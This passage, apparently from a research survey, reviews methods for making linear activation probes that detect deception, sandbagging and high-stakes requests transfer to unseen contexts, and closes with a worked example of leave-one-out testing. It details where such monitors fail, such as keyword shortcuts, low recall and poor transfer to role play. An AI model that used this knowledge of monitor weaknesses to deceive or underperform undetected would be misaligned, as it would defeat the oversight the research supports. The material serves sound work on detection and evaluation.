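An environment absent from training has no residual to use. For statements about five new groups, the shared direction had the highest average accuracy in all three combinations of model and layer. On 400 safe and unsafe requests from WildGuard, a separate dataset, the shared direction reached 79.7% accuracy on Gemma, compared with 65.7% for logistic regression. On Qwen, the gain was only three to five points. The combined score did worse than the shared one on WildGuard in every case, even though Karlekar and colleagues could assign each prompt to a training environment.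 The combination was more useful for steering the models' output.

Karlekar and colleagues also flipped a growing share of the environment labels in the grammar task. Once half of them are flipped at random, the labels carry no information about the environment. But the shared direction's accuracy on reversed data stayed between 83% and 88% on GPT-2, and between 72% and 78% on Ministral, at every noise level. They present this as robustness to labelling errors, but it also means that most of the advantage over logistic regression on this task doesn't come from knowing the environments. Some other part of the method must be responsible, perhaps the fixed length of the directions. A logistic regression with the same restriction would be a good test of that.

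### Limiting the probe to a few directions

A probe with thousands of weights can learn many shortcuts, so some researchers restrict it to a few directions. Yoo and Skapars's role-play deception probe transferred far better with this restriction, but they chose the directions using labelled examples from the target context and call the result an upper bound.

Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing directions without target data. For each of their 100 candidate directions, they gave GPT-5-mini the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest along it. The model described the contrast and rated, from 1 to 10, how useful the direction would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No direction scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 in each of two runs. One of these contrasted denial and deflection with giving details. The rejected directions included one that the ordinary probe weighted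 heavily and that depended largely on the word "No".

| Target | All directions | Chosen by GPT-5-mini | Chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding insider trading in a report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On the third dataset, where a model denies insider trading when asked directly, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, which left little to gain.

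The improvement on the insider-trading report is large, and the choice of directions didn't use target labels. The choice of layer may still have drawn on some information about the target, because Yoo and Skapars used the layer with the best cross-domain results in Ying and colleagues' work, which included a test on insider trading. The evidence comes from one model and one source dataset with only 59 honest examples. For sandbagging, an AUROC of 0.662 is still too low to be of much use.

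Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, derived their directions from a model playing characters instead of from a deception dataset. They had Llama-3.2-3B answer ten questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the directions along which these averages varied most. They then trained a probe on an ordinary deception dataset, restricting it to the first three directions. They built similar directions for sycophancy and tested on ten datasets, five for each behaviour.

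This improved transfer between most pairs of different datasets, but it lowered some results where the training and test examples came from the same dataset. That tradeoff is reasonable if the probe will be used in new contexts. However, the gains were largest where ordinary probes had transferred poorly, and a probe whose AUROC rises from 0.3 to 0.5 is still no better than chance. Several test sets also had only 22 to 40 examples.

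Mahadik and Skapars built their directions without target labels. But they tried several families of characters and note that adding more characters didn't always improve performance. If they compared these families on the same ten datasets, the results are somewhat too optimistic.

### Choosing better training data

Apollo trained its deception probe with instructions to be honest or deceptive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied how much the wording of such instructions matters in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, a later version of *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, statements, layers and token ranges. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer for 2.7% and the statements for 2.5%.

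The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including concealment, white lies and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The results depended heavily on how much they knew about the target when they chose a probe.

| Probe | Target labels used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's instructions | None | 0.689 on average |
| Best single probe | 50 examples from each of three datasets | 0.721 on average |
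| Best deception type for each dataset | All test labels | 0.797 on average |
| Probe trained on each dataset | Labelled training examples | at least 0.993 on nine of ten |

Choosing the best probe on the test data inflates the 0.797 figure, but not all of the gain is luck. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on a random half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance.

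An operator without labels would have to choose a probe based on the kind of deception they expect. To test this, the researchers generated a dataset for each of the 16 kinds by instructing a model to behave that way. The matching probe ranked among the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with 3 expected by chance, and it beat Apollo's instructions for 12. They conclude that an operator may be able to reach the higher ceiling by choosing a probe in advance. This is optimistic because the model in these datasets follows an instruction to deceive, as it does in the training data. Real deception may not fit one of the 16 kinds as clearly.

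McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tried to make the training data as varied as possible. They trained probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm. When they asked GPT-4o directly for examples, certain words revealed the labels. So they had it first invent situations and then write requests for each one in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They discarded ambiguous examples, and used a word-count classifier to find and remove others in which words like "minor" or "trivial" largely determined the label.

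The best probes, trained entirely on synthetic text, had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six other collections, including medical notes and conversations with tool use. This result doesn't isolate the effect of variety in the training text, but the probes in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* also transferred well to new styles after training on varied ones.

The filtering didn't remove every shortcut. The probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when McKenzie and colleagues deleted "emergency". At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. Further training on as few as 32 labelled examples from the target context raised the AUROC noticeably, so labelling a few examples can be worthwhile even after careful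 preparation.

### How to test transfer

The test has to leave whole contexts out of training, as Fomin did with one collection of prompts at a time. *Latent Undertow* (2026) applied the same procedure to 29 datasets. The best probe design had a mean AUROC of 0.918 on the left-out datasets, compared with 0.998 on new examples from the datasets used in training.

The developer also has to choose held-out data that lacks the shortcuts a probe could learn in training. *Rift* (2026) trained a lie probe on each of three subjects (geography, science and history) and tested it on the other two. All six transfers had an AUROC of 1.000, but the prompts shared a template across subjects, so the probe could succeed by detecting the template. The paper acknowledges that a stricter test would change the format of the deception. Researchers at Anthropic tested their fine-tuned lie detectors more strictly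 by leaving half of the lie types out of training.

Researchers should test a text-only baseline on the same left-out contexts as the probe. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) probed for whether a moral question was framed in terms of rules or of consequences. Two word-count classifiers were 100% accurate on familiar data but only 50% and 44% accurate on rewritten questions. On those rewritten questions, the activation probe got 59%, and a simple search for hand-picked keywords got 75%. Beating a fitted word-count classifier therefore doesn't show that a probe has learned more than wording. A few hand-written rules take little effort to add and can be harder to beat.

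Choosing the layer by how well it performs on the left-out context would leak that context's labels into the probe. The developer can instead repeat the procedure within the training contexts, leaving out one at a time, and choose the layer that performs best on average. The developer can choose pooling rules and penalty weights the same way.

The threshold can come from harmless examples in the training contexts, or from ordinary traffic, as in Apollo's *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Neither requires labels from the target context. Cooney and colleagues' correction of Apollo's recall shows how much recall depends on choosing the threshold correctly.

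The developer should then report recall at that threshold and the false-positive rate in the left-out context, which may no longer be 1%. An average AUROC can hide this problem. In *Latent Undertow*, a small neural-network probe had a mean AUROC of 0.844 when it was calculated separately for each left-out dataset, but only 0.747 when the researchers pooled the scores. The pooled result was lower because a score that was high in one dataset could be ordinary in another. Part of the gap may also come from training a different probe for each left-out dataset, whereas a deployed monitor uses only one.

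The performance of a probe retrained on part of the left-out context and tested on the rest is a practical upper limit on what better training could achieve.

### A small example

Suppose a developer has labelled requests from three contexts (direct questions, long documents and role play) and can read activations from either of two layers. Each activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers, each with variance 1, and the probe is a difference of means.

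- At layer 10, the gap between harmful and harmless requests is (2, 2) for direct questions and documents, but (2, −1) for role play. The second number reflects alarming words. Role play also raises the first number by 1 in every request.
- At layer 20, the gap is (2, 0) in every context, and role play changes nothing else.

If the developer mixes all three contexts and splits them at random, layer 10 wins with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.92.

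Now the developer leaves out role play. To choose the layer, the developer trains on direct questions and tests on documents, then does the reverse. Layer 10 scores 0.98 and layer 20 scores 0.92, so the developer chooses layer 10. The probe trained on both contexts has the direction (1, 1). On role play, its separation is (2 − 1)/√2 = 0.71, which gives an AUROC of 0.69.

When direct questions are left out instead, the layer test runs between documents and role play. Layer 10 averages only 0.71 on that test, so the developer chooses layer 20. Leaving out documents gives the same result. For the table, we assume that the text-only baseline uses only the second number at layer 10, and that the threshold flags 1% of harmless requests in the training contexts.

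| Left out | Layer chosen | Probe AUROC | Text-only AUROC | False-positive rate | Recall | Retrained AUROC, same layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 10 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 5% | 18% | 0.94 |
| Direct questions | 20 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Documents | 20 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |

On direct questions and documents, the text-only baseline does as well as the probe, so only role play provides evidence that the probe detects more than alarming words. A probe retrained on role play reaches an AUROC of 0.94, so the transferred probe misses most of a signal that is present. Choosing the layer without role play didn't prevent this failure, because the other two contexts showed no sign of it. Holding out role play did reveal the failure, whereas the random split had given an AUROC of 0.93.

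For the final probe, the developer can use all three contexts to choose the layer. Averaged over the three left-out contexts, layer 10 scores 0.87 and layer 20 scores 0.92, so layer 20 is now the better choice. The probe's performance in a fourth context remains uncertain, even if each of the three contains thousands of prompts, because the developer has sampled only three contexts.
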